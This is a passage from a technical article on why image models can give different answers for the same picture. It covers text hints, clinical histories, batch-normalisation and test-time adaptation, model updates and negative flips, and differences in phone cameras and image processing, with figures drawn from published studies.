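Vo and colleagues found examples much less helpful for one of their models. They added two example images, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, and left the test images unchanged. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the example labels were correct. The researchers then worded the labels more strongly and added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, which is real evidence about the picture. GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.81%. o4-mini gave the usual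 number in 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy was still only 8.30% because it mostly replaced one wrong number with another. Text can therefore stop a model from giving the expected answer without improving how well it reads the picture.

### Clinical text with the same scan

Doctors usually know something about the patient when they read a scan, and a model that didn't use the patient's history would waste evidence. If only one of two deployments received the notes, they could report different probabilities for the same X-ray and both be right, as could two clinics with different disease prevalence.

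It is hard to decide when the text has influenced the answer too much. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of how readily medical vision-language models agree with users, adds false claims to questions about medical images. In one group of wordings, the user claims long experience in radiology, sometimes more than 20 years, and gives a wrong answer with complete confidence. Asking about the same scan with and without such a claim isolates the claim's effect.

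A changed answer in this kind of test can be reasonable, because an experienced radiologist's opinion is also evidence. Suppose a model has to choose between diagnoses A and B, and the scan favours A by 4 to 1. A radiologist who is right nine times out of ten in such cases, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, says B. The odds become 4 to 9, so B is now the better answer. If the scan had favoured A by 1,000 to 1, the odds would still be 111 to 1 for A, and switching would be an error. When every claim in a test is false, both switches count as errors, although only the second shows undue influence.

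A better way to detect undue influence is to change the wording and keep the facts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 11 language models this way, using written cases without images. When one case was in a clinical voice, eight models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. When the same clinical facts came in what the paper calls a cultural voice, eight chose Lewy body dementia. Larger models were more accurate, but the paper found no sign that they were less sensitive to the wording. Adding the same scan to both versions would extend the test to vision-language models. If the answers then differed more than they do between identical requests, the extra difference would come from the wording.

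To check whether a model uses the history properly, researchers need a second test in which the facts change. They can pair each scan with several histories and compare the shift in the model's probability with the shift that each history justifies. The table shows the correct results for a history that triples the odds, as a fever and cough might for pneumonia.

| Probability from the scan alone | Probability with the history |
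|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

A model that went from 1% to 60% would have multiplied the odds by about 150 instead of 3. The right factor is how much more common the history is among people with the disease than among those without it, which can be calculated from patient records. As with location priors, multiplying by this factor counts the same evidence twice if the notes already describe the shadow on the X-ray.

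A model can be well calibrated on ordinary patients and still rely too much on their histories, because most histories point to the right diagnosis. Someone with years of lung disease may come in with a broken rib, and a model that follows the notes could report the lung disease and miss the fracture. Hospitals therefore need separate results for patients whose scan and history point to different diagnoses.

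## An image processed alongside different images

Systems that process images in batches can give a different output for the same image when the other images in its batch change. This doesn't happen in most image classifiers, apart from rounding differences that depend on the batch size. It happens mainly in systems that use incoming images to adjust to new conditions, such as fog or a new camera. Some of these systems keep the adjustments, so the images a deployment has already processed affect its later outputs.

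### Batch normalisation

Many image networks rescale their activations with a technique called batch normalisation. A network looks for each of its learned features at every position in an image, and the activations for one feature form a channel. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation (a measure of spread), then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift:

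output = scale × (activation − mean) / standard deviation + shift

During training, the network computes the mean and standard deviation across all images and positions in the current batch. It also keeps a running average of both. In ordinary use, it applies those frozen averages to every image, so the other images in the batch don't affect the result.

Suppose the frozen mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. An activation of 5 becomes (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5. If the layer instead uses the mean of the current batch, and that mean is 8, the same image and weights give (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5. Many networks then keep positive values and replace negative ones with 0, so the next layer receives 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

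### Using the batch to correct for fog or a new camera

Frozen statistics describe the training images, which may look different from the images a deployment receives. Suppose fog adds 4 to every activation in the example. An object that gives 5 in clear weather then gives 9, which the frozen statistics turn into 2.5 instead of 0.5. Using the statistics of a batch of foggy pictures corrects this, because the batch mean also rises from 4 to 8 and (9 − 8)/2 is again 0.5. But if one clear picture arrives in a mostly foggy batch, its activation of 5 becomes about −1.5 instead of 0.5.

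Test-time adaptation methods adjust a deployed model using the unlabelled images it receives. The simplest recomputes only the mean and standard deviation for each batch. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), Nado, Padhy and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet test images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. With this method, a ResNet-50 classifier reached a mean corruption error of 60.28% (lower is better). They knew of no better result at the time from a model without extra data augmentation or changes to its training.

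The method needs fairly large batches. In tests on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, batches of 100 gave most of the benefit, and larger batches added little.

Using batch statistics also lowered accuracy when conditions had hardly changed. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, accuracy fell from 62.02% with frozen statistics to 58.32% with batch statistics. The frozen statistics still described these photographs well, and the batch statistics were a noisier estimate. Two deployments of this ResNet-50, one using each method, would disagree on at least 3.7% of the photographs.

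### When most of the batch shows one class

Subtracting the batch mean treats the batch's average as normal, so it removes whatever the images have in common. This helps if all the images are foggy, but it can remove useful evidence if they all show the same class of object. Suppose a channel that responds to wheels has an activation of 8 for cars, and its activations in training had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalizing with these frozen training statistics turns a car's 8 into 2. In a batch of cars from a motorway camera, the mean is 8, so every car gets 0. A location prior would have the opposite effect, making "car" more likely on a motorway.

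Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *NOTE*, using batches of 64 images. They compared shuffled images with streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. The table gives error rates on corrupted images.

| Test collection | Frozen statistics | Batch statistics, shuffled | Batch statistics, classes grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 10 classes | 42.3% | 21.6% | 73.4% |
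| CIFAR-100-C, 100 classes | 66.6% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-C, 1,000 classes | 86.1% | 76.0% | 96.9% |

When the researchers sorted the ImageNet-C test images, the error rate rose by 20.9 percentage points, so the order alone must have changed the answer for at least 20.9% of the images.

Real sequences of images can cause the same problem. On consecutive frames from the KITTI driving collection, altered to look rainy, the error rate was 12.3% with frozen statistics and 35.4% with batch statistics. Larger batches reduced the harm in the CIFAR-10-C test because they contained a better mix of classes, but a system has to wait longer to fill them.

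### Past traffic that changes the weights

A model that uses temporary batch statistics discards them after each batch, so if the same batch arrives a week later, the model gives the same answers, apart from rounding. Other methods change the weights and keep the changes, so each deployment gradually becomes a different model. These changes happen during use and without labels, unlike retraining by the developer.

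TENT, a widely used method from 2021, does both. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, explain that it replaces the frozen statistics with those of the batch and also updates the learned scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The updates reduce entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

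Here p is the probability of a class, and the sum runs over all classes. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. TENT therefore pushes the model towards confident predictions, whether or not the leading class is correct. If that class is wrong, the update reinforces the error for later images.

TENT can work well with large, varied batches. The survey compared methods on CIFAR-10-C, presenting 15 types of image corruption one after another. The error rate was 43.5% without adaptation, 20.7% with TENT and 17.8% with EATA, a later method that learns only from images with fairly certain predictions.

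The results are very different when images arrive one at a time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, using ImageNet-C and a ResNet-50 that normalises each image separately, so the only other images that could affect an output were earlier ones. They restored the original weights before each type of corruption in one test, and let the model keep adapting through all 15 types in the other. The table gives accuracy on images with altered brightness, the 11th type in the sequence.

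| Method | Original weights restored first | After 500,000 images with other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 69.80% | 1.48% |
| SAR | 71.95% | 6.33% |
| EATA | 69.40% | 54.08% |
| OriTTA | 72.80% | 63.05% |

With TENT, past traffic must have changed the answer for at least 68% of these pictures.

OriTTA is Hwang and colleagues' own method. Before deployment, it uses the original classifier to set a fixed target for each class. It then moves the model's internal representations of selected images towards these targets. It also stores one image per predicted class and regularly reclassifies the stored images. If more than a quarter of them fall into a single class, it restores the original weights. Its average accuracy across all 15 corruptions was 49.59% when the weights were restored each time and 40.81% when they were not. It had the highest average in all 16 of the paper's combinations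 of model, image order and resetting rule, but its answers still depended on past traffic, which changed at least 9.75% of them on the brightness pictures.

Chance differences in the order of the images can also matter. Hwang and colleagues ran the fog test 100 times with different random seeds, which set the order. Accuracy fell below 5% in 66 runs with a method called DeYO, 62 with SaTeen and 33 with ReCAP, but never with OriTTA. Two deployments using ReCAP could start with the same weights and process the same foggy images in different orders, and one could fall below 5% accuracy while the other kept working.

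These corruptions are all artificial, and gains on more natural changes can be much smaller. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports 41.83% accuracy without adaptation and about 43.5% with its method at every batch size tested from 1 to 128. Maharana and colleagues warn against using benchmark scores as a guide to performance in deployment, where changes can be mixed and don't follow a fixed order.

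When users share an adapting system, hostile images from one user can affect the results of others.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze the statistics. If the weights are frozen too, neither the other images in the batch nor earlier traffic can change the output for an image, apart from rounding. The drawback is lower accuracy when conditions change. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared frozen, batch and mixed statistics on CIFAR-10-C, and the table gives the error rates for different batch sizes.

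| Statistics | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.27% | 18.27% | 18.27% | 18.27% |
| Current batch | 14.49% | 17.10% | 26.28% | 90.00% |
| Mixed, preset weight (AdaptiveBN) | 12.21% | 12.89% | 14.51% | 16.14% |
| Mixed, learned weights (TTN) | 11.67% | 12.13% | 13.93% | 17.99% |

Freezing lowered accuracy by less than 4 points here compared with using batches of 200, but by more than 20 points in Gong and colleagues' shuffled CIFAR-10-C test. The two studies used different networks, and adaptation helps a network less if it already classifies corrupted pictures well. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies systems in which one copy of a model guides the adaptation of another. It also reports better overall performance when the guiding copy's statistics adapt than when they stay frozen.

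Another option is to normalise each image by itself, which removes the influence of neighbours but requires a suitable network. The 90% error rate in the table is no better than guessing among ten classes, because the network was trained on statistics from many images. Networks with group or layer normalisation are trained on statistics from one image at a time. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found them more stable during adaptation than networks with batch normalisation when batches were small, conditions were mixed or the balance of classes changed. But normalising each channel of each image separately can discard too much information. In Nado and colleagues' tests, it made the probabilities better calibrated but lowered accuracy.

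Gong and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses the frozen statistics and corrects them only when an image's own statistics differ by more than a set margin. For example, if the frozen mean is 4 and the margin is 1, an image with a mean of 4.5 keeps the frozen value, while one with a mean of 8 uses 7. On CIFAR-10-C, this correction alone gave an error rate of 24.6% whether the classes were shuffled or grouped. Batch statistics gave an error rate 3 points lower on shuffled images, but 73.4% on grouped ones. Developers have to build the correction into the network during training.

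Mixed statistics combine the frozen values with those of the batch. If w is the weight of the batch, then:

mixed mean = w × batch mean + (1 − w) × frozen mean

With w = 0.1, the means of 8 and 4 from the earlier example give a mixed mean of 4.4. The mixed variance also includes a term for the gap between the two means, which raises the standard deviation from 2 to about 2.33. The clear picture's activation of 5 becomes about 0.26, so the next unit stays on. The foggy picture's 9 becomes about 1.97, which is closer to the ideal 0.5 than the 2.5 from frozen statistics, but still far from it. A small weight reduces the influence of the other images in the batch, but it also makes the correction smaller.

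In TTN, each channel has its own weight, which Lim and colleagues set in an extra round of training on labelled images. TTN did better than frozen statistics at every batch size tested on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C, with one image at a time, its error rate was 57.71%, compared with 46.75% for frozen statistics. When a batch mixes several conditions, *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) instead divides it into groups and normalises each group separately. An image's result still depends on the other images in its batch, but less on those from different conditions.

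An operator can also estimate statistics for the new conditions once and store them, like the farm average in the cow example. When Nado and colleagues reused the statistics from the first batch of each type of corruption, performance fell only slightly. Most of the benefit therefore came from using statistics that matched the conditions, and it mattered little which other images were in the batch. Two deployments that store statistics from different first batches can still give different outputs for the same image.

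Using stored statistics for a new camera can make a model less accurate on images from the old ones. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) tested this in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, using a range of adaptation methods on six sets of changing images. In networks with batch normalisation that were also retrained on a few earlier pictures, adapting to a new kind of image typically raised accuracy on it from 43.2% to 55.7% but lowered accuracy on the earlier kinds from 65.9% to 42.3%.

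The proposed remedy, DOSE, keeps separate statistics for the different kinds of image. It estimates how likely a picture is to belong to the new kind and uses that probability to weight the new statistics against the old ones. With DOSE, accuracy was 55.1% on the new kind and 65.7% on the earlier ones, and no answer depended on the other images in the batch. DOSE helps little when the kinds differ in content rather than appearance, because its simple measurements can't tell them apart. It also doesn't make every adaptation method safe. One combination with a vision transformer, a type of network without batch normalisation, scored 62.6 points lower than the same model without adaptation.

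## One image given to retrained or updated versions of a model

Two deployments with the same product name can have different weights. Version 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms, became available to clinics in December 2024. A hospital that kept version 1.7 would get different scores for some of the same images, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The weights in these deployments stay fixed between releases, unlike those in systems that adapt during use.

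### How new weights change the learned prior

The frequency of each class in the training data can vary by region. For the same ambiguous X-ray, a version that had learned Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate would assign a much higher probability of pneumonia than one that had learned the NIH's lower rate. Versions trained on data from different regions can also learn different associations between objects and their surroundings.

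Local fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of images, such as those from one hospital. It shifts the model's predictions towards the local mix of patients. Because it usually changes many weights, it can also alter predictions about conditions missing from the local images.

Models fine-tuned from the same weights can still give different outputs for the same image. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned two classifiers on the same iNaturalist photographs, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 59.3% and 58.9%, but on 7.77% of the test images the first was right and the second was wrong. When two hospitals each fine-tune a model on their own patients' images, the difference in training data is another reason for the outputs to differ.

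When customers install an update at different times, some have a model trained on newer images or more classes. The probabilities of all classes must add up to 1, so a new class can take probability from an old one that resembles it. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) show this in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* with a small classifier that could already recognize cats. When they added a dog class, the classifier's internal representations of cats and dogs began to overlap.

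Separate training runs on the same images leave the class frequencies alone, but they can still produce models that rely on different clues.

### Equally accurate models with different clues

Suppose every training picture of a cow shows a cow's shape in a field, and every other picture shows neither. The model scores the shape and the field separately, each as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and answers "cow" if the weighted sum of the two scores is above 0.

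| Model | Cow in a field | No cow, no field | Cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × shape + 1 × background | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| B: 1 × shape + 3 × background | 4 | −4 | −2 |

Both models classify every training picture correctly and with the same score, so a test on similar pictures gives no reason to prefer either. Only model A recognises the cow on the beach, because model B relies much more on the background. The random seed sets the starting weights, and different starting weights can produce a model that relies on a different combination of clues.

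*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new images from the same conditions as the training data. Stress tests, which use images that differ from the training data in some chosen way, can show that such models are not interchangeable, though developers often assume they are.

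D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They performed about equally well on images from the camera types in the training data, but their results varied much more on a camera type missing from that data. A clinic with that type of camera could get a better or worse model depending on the seed, and the developer's standard test would not show which. The experiment compared the networks' overall performance, so it doesn't show how many patients would get different answers from different networks.

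### Fifty versions of the same medical model

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) counted the images on which such networks disagree. They trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations of five medical image collections and four network designs. Within a combination, all 50 started from the same ImageNet weights, apart from a new final layer with random values. The networks differed only in the seed for that layer.

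With a design called ConvNeXt, the 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of the blood-cell test images. With a design called EfficientNetB2, they disagreed on 50% of the breast ultrasound test images. These figures count every image on which even one network differed from the rest, so two deployments would disagree less often. If one network out of 50 differs on an image, two networks picked at random have only a 4% chance of disagreeing on it.

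Accuracy also limits disagreement, since two models can differ only where at least one is wrong. The blood-cell networks averaged 99.2% accuracy, so two typical ones could differ on at most 1.6% of images. The ultrasound networks averaged 88.5%, so two typical ones could differ on up to 23%.

Lockfisch and colleagues describe nearly all of the networks within each combination as statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. On small test sets, this is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and for one design the method could not distinguish an error rate of 9.6% from rates up to almost 21.8%. A paired test, which compares two networks' errors on the same images, found more differences. Some of these networks may be less accurate than others, but a developer with 156 test images would have trouble telling which.

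Switching to a larger network can make models trained with different seeds agree more often if it raises accuracy. On cross-sectional scans of the retina, a larger version of EfficientNet raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with unanimous answers rose by 9.9 points. On chest X-rays, average accuracy was 82.8% with the larger version and 83.0% with the smaller one, but 5.2% of cases changed from unanimous to disputed or the reverse. An update that barely changes average accuracy can still change which patients get an answer that depends on the seed.

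A clinic could also run several networks and accept an answer only when they all agree, leaving the other images to a doctor. In Lockfisch and colleagues' tests, this made the accepted answers more accurate and, in most combinations, more stable. But it left more images without an automatic answer and couldn't catch errors that all the networks shared, which were common on the chest X-rays.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to make equally accurate models of any kind agree more often: correcting training labels that none of these models can predict, using validation data to fix local biases, and adjusting pairs of models where their predictions conflict. Developers can then train a single model to reproduce the reconciled predictions.

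### Correct answers that an update breaks

A negative flip is an image that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that are negative flips.

Suppose an old version classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An update corrects 60 of its 100 errors but breaks 40 of its correct answers, a negative flip rate of 4%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but two deployments running different versions would disagree on at least 100 images, the 60 corrected and the 40 broken. They would disagree on more if they gave different wrong answers for some of the 40 images that both get wrong.

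Negative flips, where a new model gets an image wrong that the old one got right, occur even when overall accuracy doesn't improve. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the ImageNet test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of these are negative flips, replacing one network with the other changes 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still changed about 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

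The negative flip rate would be higher if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example with 1,000 images, the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one is wrong 8% of the time, so independent errors would give a rate of 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2%. The actual rate of 4% is 56% of that. For two ResNet-18 networks trained separately on ImageNet, the actual rate was about 30% of the rate expected from independent errors, which means that they tended to fail on the same images. Negative flips were more common among images with uncertain predictions, but uncertainty did not separate them clearly enough from other images for an operator to identify in advance which answers an update would break.

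### Training the new version to keep correct answers

Yan and colleagues' remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty to training when the new version's scores move away from the old version's. The penalty is larger for images that the old version got right:

penalty = Σ (α + β × c) × distance between the two versions' scores

The sum runs over the training images, and c is 1 if the old version classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image that the old version got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. For two ResNet-18 networks, these settings lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%. Weighting all images equally gave 3.90%, and using only the images that the old version got right gave 5.25%.

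The table shows results for four kinds of update on ImageNet. The shares of corrected images are calculated from the published error and flip rates.

| Change in the update | Training | New accuracy | Images corrected | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | Ordinary | 69.71% | 6.39% | 6.44% |
| Random start only | Focal distillation | 69.53% | 2.12% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 74.15% | 9.28% | 4.89% |
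| Larger network | Focal distillation | 73.47% | 6.63% | 2.92% |
| More training images | Ordinary | 76.35% | 8.91% | 3.98% |
| More training images | Focal distillation | 75.23% | 6.53% | 2.85% |
| Larger network and more images | Ordinary | 76.19% | 15.09% | 3.56% |
| Larger network and more images | Focal distillation | 72.10% | 10.23% | 2.44% |

Yan and colleagues say that focal distillation slightly increases the error rate. That is fair for the first update, where accuracy fell by 0.18 points, but not for the last, where it fell by 4.09 points. In the last update, focal distillation kept about 11 more correct answers per 1,000 images but made about 49 fewer corrections. This is probably because the penalty pushes the new version's outputs toward the old version's on every image, including those the old version got wrong, which does more harm when the old version is much weaker.

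Averaging many networks avoids this trade-off. When the old and new versions each consisted of 16 ResNet-18 networks, the negative flip rate was 1.70% and accuracy rose to about 74%, but each answer took about 16 times as much computation as with a single network.

Ricci and colleagues developed a newer method for updates that add classes. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the network needs less evidence to recognise a new class and has to learn larger decision margins for the old ones. They remove the bonus after training, which leaves the old classes with an advantage. To limit the harm to the new classes, the network also learns from two other models, the old version and an ordinary model trained on all the classes.

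An ImageNet test of the method used an old version trained on 500 classes and a new one trained on 1,000. The negative flip rate was 9.15% with ordinary training, 8.09% with a form of focal distillation and 6.09% with the new method. Overall accuracy was 67.2% with the new method and 67.1% with ordinary training, so the method does not seem to reduce accuracy.

However, the error rate on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Half of the test images belong to the new classes, so the error rate on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The method benefits existing users, but anyone who wanted the update for its new classes gets a model that is worse at recognizing them than one produced by ordinary training.

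Researchers now also count flips outside image classification. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) applies the idea to searches that match pictures with text, where a negative flip is a search that worked before an update and fails afterwards. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old version running and, for each input, choose between the two versions' answers or combine them. The paper's own method trains a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many previously correct answers it loses.

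### An update to a mammography program

Larsen and colleagues ran both versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres. For version 2.1, the maker changed the network's design, added training data from more scanner makers and breast centres, and changed how it sampled the data. Both versions score examinations from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. The table shows how the update changed which cancers got the top score. Here, interval cancers are those found within two years of a screening that did not detect them.

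| Cancers | Top score from both versions | Only from version 2.1 | Only from version 1.7 | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 found at screening | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| 200 interval cancers | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

Version 1.7 gave 45.0% of the interval cancers the top score of 10 and version 2.1 gave it to 44.5%, but 47 of the 200 interval cancers gained or lost that score. A programme that acted only on a score of 10 would have flagged 81 more cancers after the update and stopped flagging 35 others.

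Both radiologists had judged the mammogram negative for 20 of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score under version 2.1. For these women, version 1.7 might have given a warning that neither the radiologists nor version 2.1 gave. But some of these cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case version 1.7's high score could have been luck.

The update also gave the top score to more examinations without a known cancer (11,827 compared with 11,231), and flagging more examinations would find a few more cancers even without a better model. The new version also ranked the examinations better, raising the AUC for all 937 cancers from 0.908 to 0.928. All the images came from one make of scanner, and the flips could be more or less common on others.

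### Familiar errors or fewer errors

Long-time users of a program may know when to distrust it, and an update makes some of that knowledge wrong. *Is a score enough?* points out that after an update, a score of 3 may no longer stand for the same level of suspicion. Radiologists may not know that the program has been updated. An update can also break other software that relies on the model's output, which Yan and colleagues give as a reason companies seldom update their models.

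In the example with 1,000 images, the update makes the model more accurate but can still leave more uncaught errors, because users are familiar with the old version's errors. Suppose users catch a share s of the errors they know from the old version, but none of the 40 new ones. Then 100 × (1 − s) errors remain uncaught with the old version, and 40 × (1 − s) + 40 after the update. If users catch 90% of the familiar errors, the update raises the number of uncaught errors from 10 to 44. If they catch only 20%, the update lowers it from 80 to 72. The number is the same for both versions when users catch a third of the familiar errors.

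The old version has this advantage only until users learn the new version's error pattern. If they eventually catch 90% of the new version's errors, 8 remain, compared with 10 before the update. Keeping the old version permanently would avoid the adjustment period but leave more errors uncaught in the long run.

How quickly users learn a version's errors depends on whether they see them. Someone who sorts holiday photographs notices a wrong label at once. In breast screening, a missed cancer may go undetected for two years, so radiologists have little chance to learn which cancers a particular version misses. The case for the more accurate version is therefore stronger for a program like Transpara, if radiologists know about the update and what the new scores mean.

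*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes European and American rules that let manufacturers update a medical model without new approval if they meet certain conditions. If updates become more frequent, users will have less time to learn each version's errors, which weakens the case for preserving those errors in later versions.

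## One image on different phones and servers

Two phones can give different object labels for the same scene even if they run the same weights, use the same decision rule and receive no side information. The difference then comes from how each phone turns light into pixels, how its software prepares those pixels or, more rarely, rounding in the arithmetic.

### Five phones in front of one screen

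In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues measured these differences with MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones. They kept its weights fixed after training on ImageNet. They mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola in front of a computer screen, in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app made each phone photograph every picture. After five rounds they had 68,125 photographs and checked the model's answers by hand.

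The model's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14–17% of the images, it was right on at least one phone and clearly wrong on at least one other. Results from different phones can disagree on many images even when accuracy is similar, just as a model update can correct some answers and break others with little change in accuracy.

Each phone took its own photograph, so the model received different pixels from each one. Even a single phone's photographs vary. The Galaxy S10 took two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart without anyone touching it, and the model classified one as "bubble" and the other as "water bottle". But repeated photographs from one phone produced much less disagreement than photographs from different phones, so random noise explains only part of the 14–17%.

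On most of the images that got different answers, the model had low confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong, so a slight change in the pixels could change the answer. On a noticeable minority, it had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

### Compression and image processing

A camera's sensor produces raw data, which an image signal processor turns into a photograph by filling in missing colour values, reducing noise and correcting for the lens. The phone then compresses the photograph into a JPEG file on the Samsung and a HEIF file on the iPhone. Of the five phones, only these two could also save raw files. The researchers took those raw files and varied one processing step at a time on a computer.

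| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy of each | Right in one version, wrong in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9%, 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.4% | 9.66% |
| Processing software | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 54.75%, 49.96% | 14.11% |

Accuracy was highest at the lowest JPEG quality, so compression did more than destroy details that the model needed. It corrected some answers and made others wrong. Changing the processing software did the same. Accuracy was 4.79 points higher with ImageMagick than with Photoshop, and the results differed on 14.11% of the images, so about 9.5% of the images must have been right only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop.

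The three rates overlap, so they cannot be added. They are also hard to rank exactly, because comparing four file formats gives more chances for disagreement than comparing two programs. Still, processing produced the most disagreement, even though it had the fewest versions.

Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences in image processing explain most of the disagreement between phones, but their evidence is mixed. They could not control the phones' own processors, so they used Photoshop and ImageMagick as substitutes. The difference between two phones' processing might be larger or smaller than the difference between these programs. When the researchers used ImageMagick to convert raw files from both phones in the same way, disagreement fell by only 11.5% relative to the phones' own JPEGs. If processing and compression had caused most of the disagreement, using the same steps for both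 phones should have removed most of it.

The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that a phone may already have partly processed a "raw" file. Lenses and sensors could account for the rest, as they may between makes of mammography scanner. The experiment therefore shows that changing the processing software can by itself alter about 14% of the answers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between these phones the software caused.

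### The same files on five other phones

To remove the camera from the comparison, Cidon and colleagues ran MobileNetV2 on stored photographs from Caltech101, a standard collection of object pictures. They used five other phones, made by Samsung, Huawei, Google, Sony and Xiaomi. With JPEG files, the model was right on one phone and wrong on another for 0.64% of the pictures.

The phones fell into two groups. The Huawei and the Xiaomi gave exactly the same answers and confidences, and the other three phones agreed with one another. The researchers then computed a hash of each picture after the phone had loaded it. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that in practice changes if any pixel changes. The Huawei and Xiaomi hashes differed from those of the other three phones, so the pixels were already different before the model did any arithmetic.

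The researchers repeated the test with PNG files and found no such disagreement on any phone. PNG compression is lossless, so all correct decoders return the same pixel values. JPEG decoders have some freedom in how they calculate the pixels. The 0.64% disagreement therefore came from decoding, and an app could avoid it by including its own JPEG decoder instead of using the phone's.

Disagreement fell from at least 14% with live photographs to under 1% with stored files. The two tests used different phones and pictures, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The PNG result is also good evidence that the phones' processors and operating systems mattered little for this network. However, that test covered only five phones and one small classifier. Results may vary more when a phone runs a model on its graphics processor or on a neural processing unit, a chip designed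 for this kind of arithmetic.

### Resizing, colour and number formats

Developers often train a model with one set of software and install it with another. *SysNoise* changed the settings one at a time on more than 20 networks. Apart from decoding, the changes were:

- **Resizing.** Software has to calculate pixel values at positions that the original picture doesn't have. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel, while bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the surrounding ones. A quarter of the way from a pixel of 100 to one of 200, the first method gives 100 and the second 125.
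- **Colour conversion.** Some chips decode pictures into a format that separates brightness from colour, and the conversion back to red, green and blue isn't exact.
- **Number format.** Training usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, but some hardware accepts only 16-bit ones or 8-bit integers.
- **Pooling at the edge.** A pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping the largest value in each small window. Hardware makers differ on whether the last window may extend past the edge.

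The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four networks lost on ImageNet. ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and MCUNet is a tiny network for microcontrollers.

| Change | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Base | MCUNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another decoder, average | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Another resizing method, average | 0.75 | 1.48 | 0.43 | 4.02 |
| Another resizing method, worst | 1.69 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 9.31 |
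| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Pooling at the edge | 1.24 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| All changes together | 3.95 | 5.03 | 2.89 | 9.97 |

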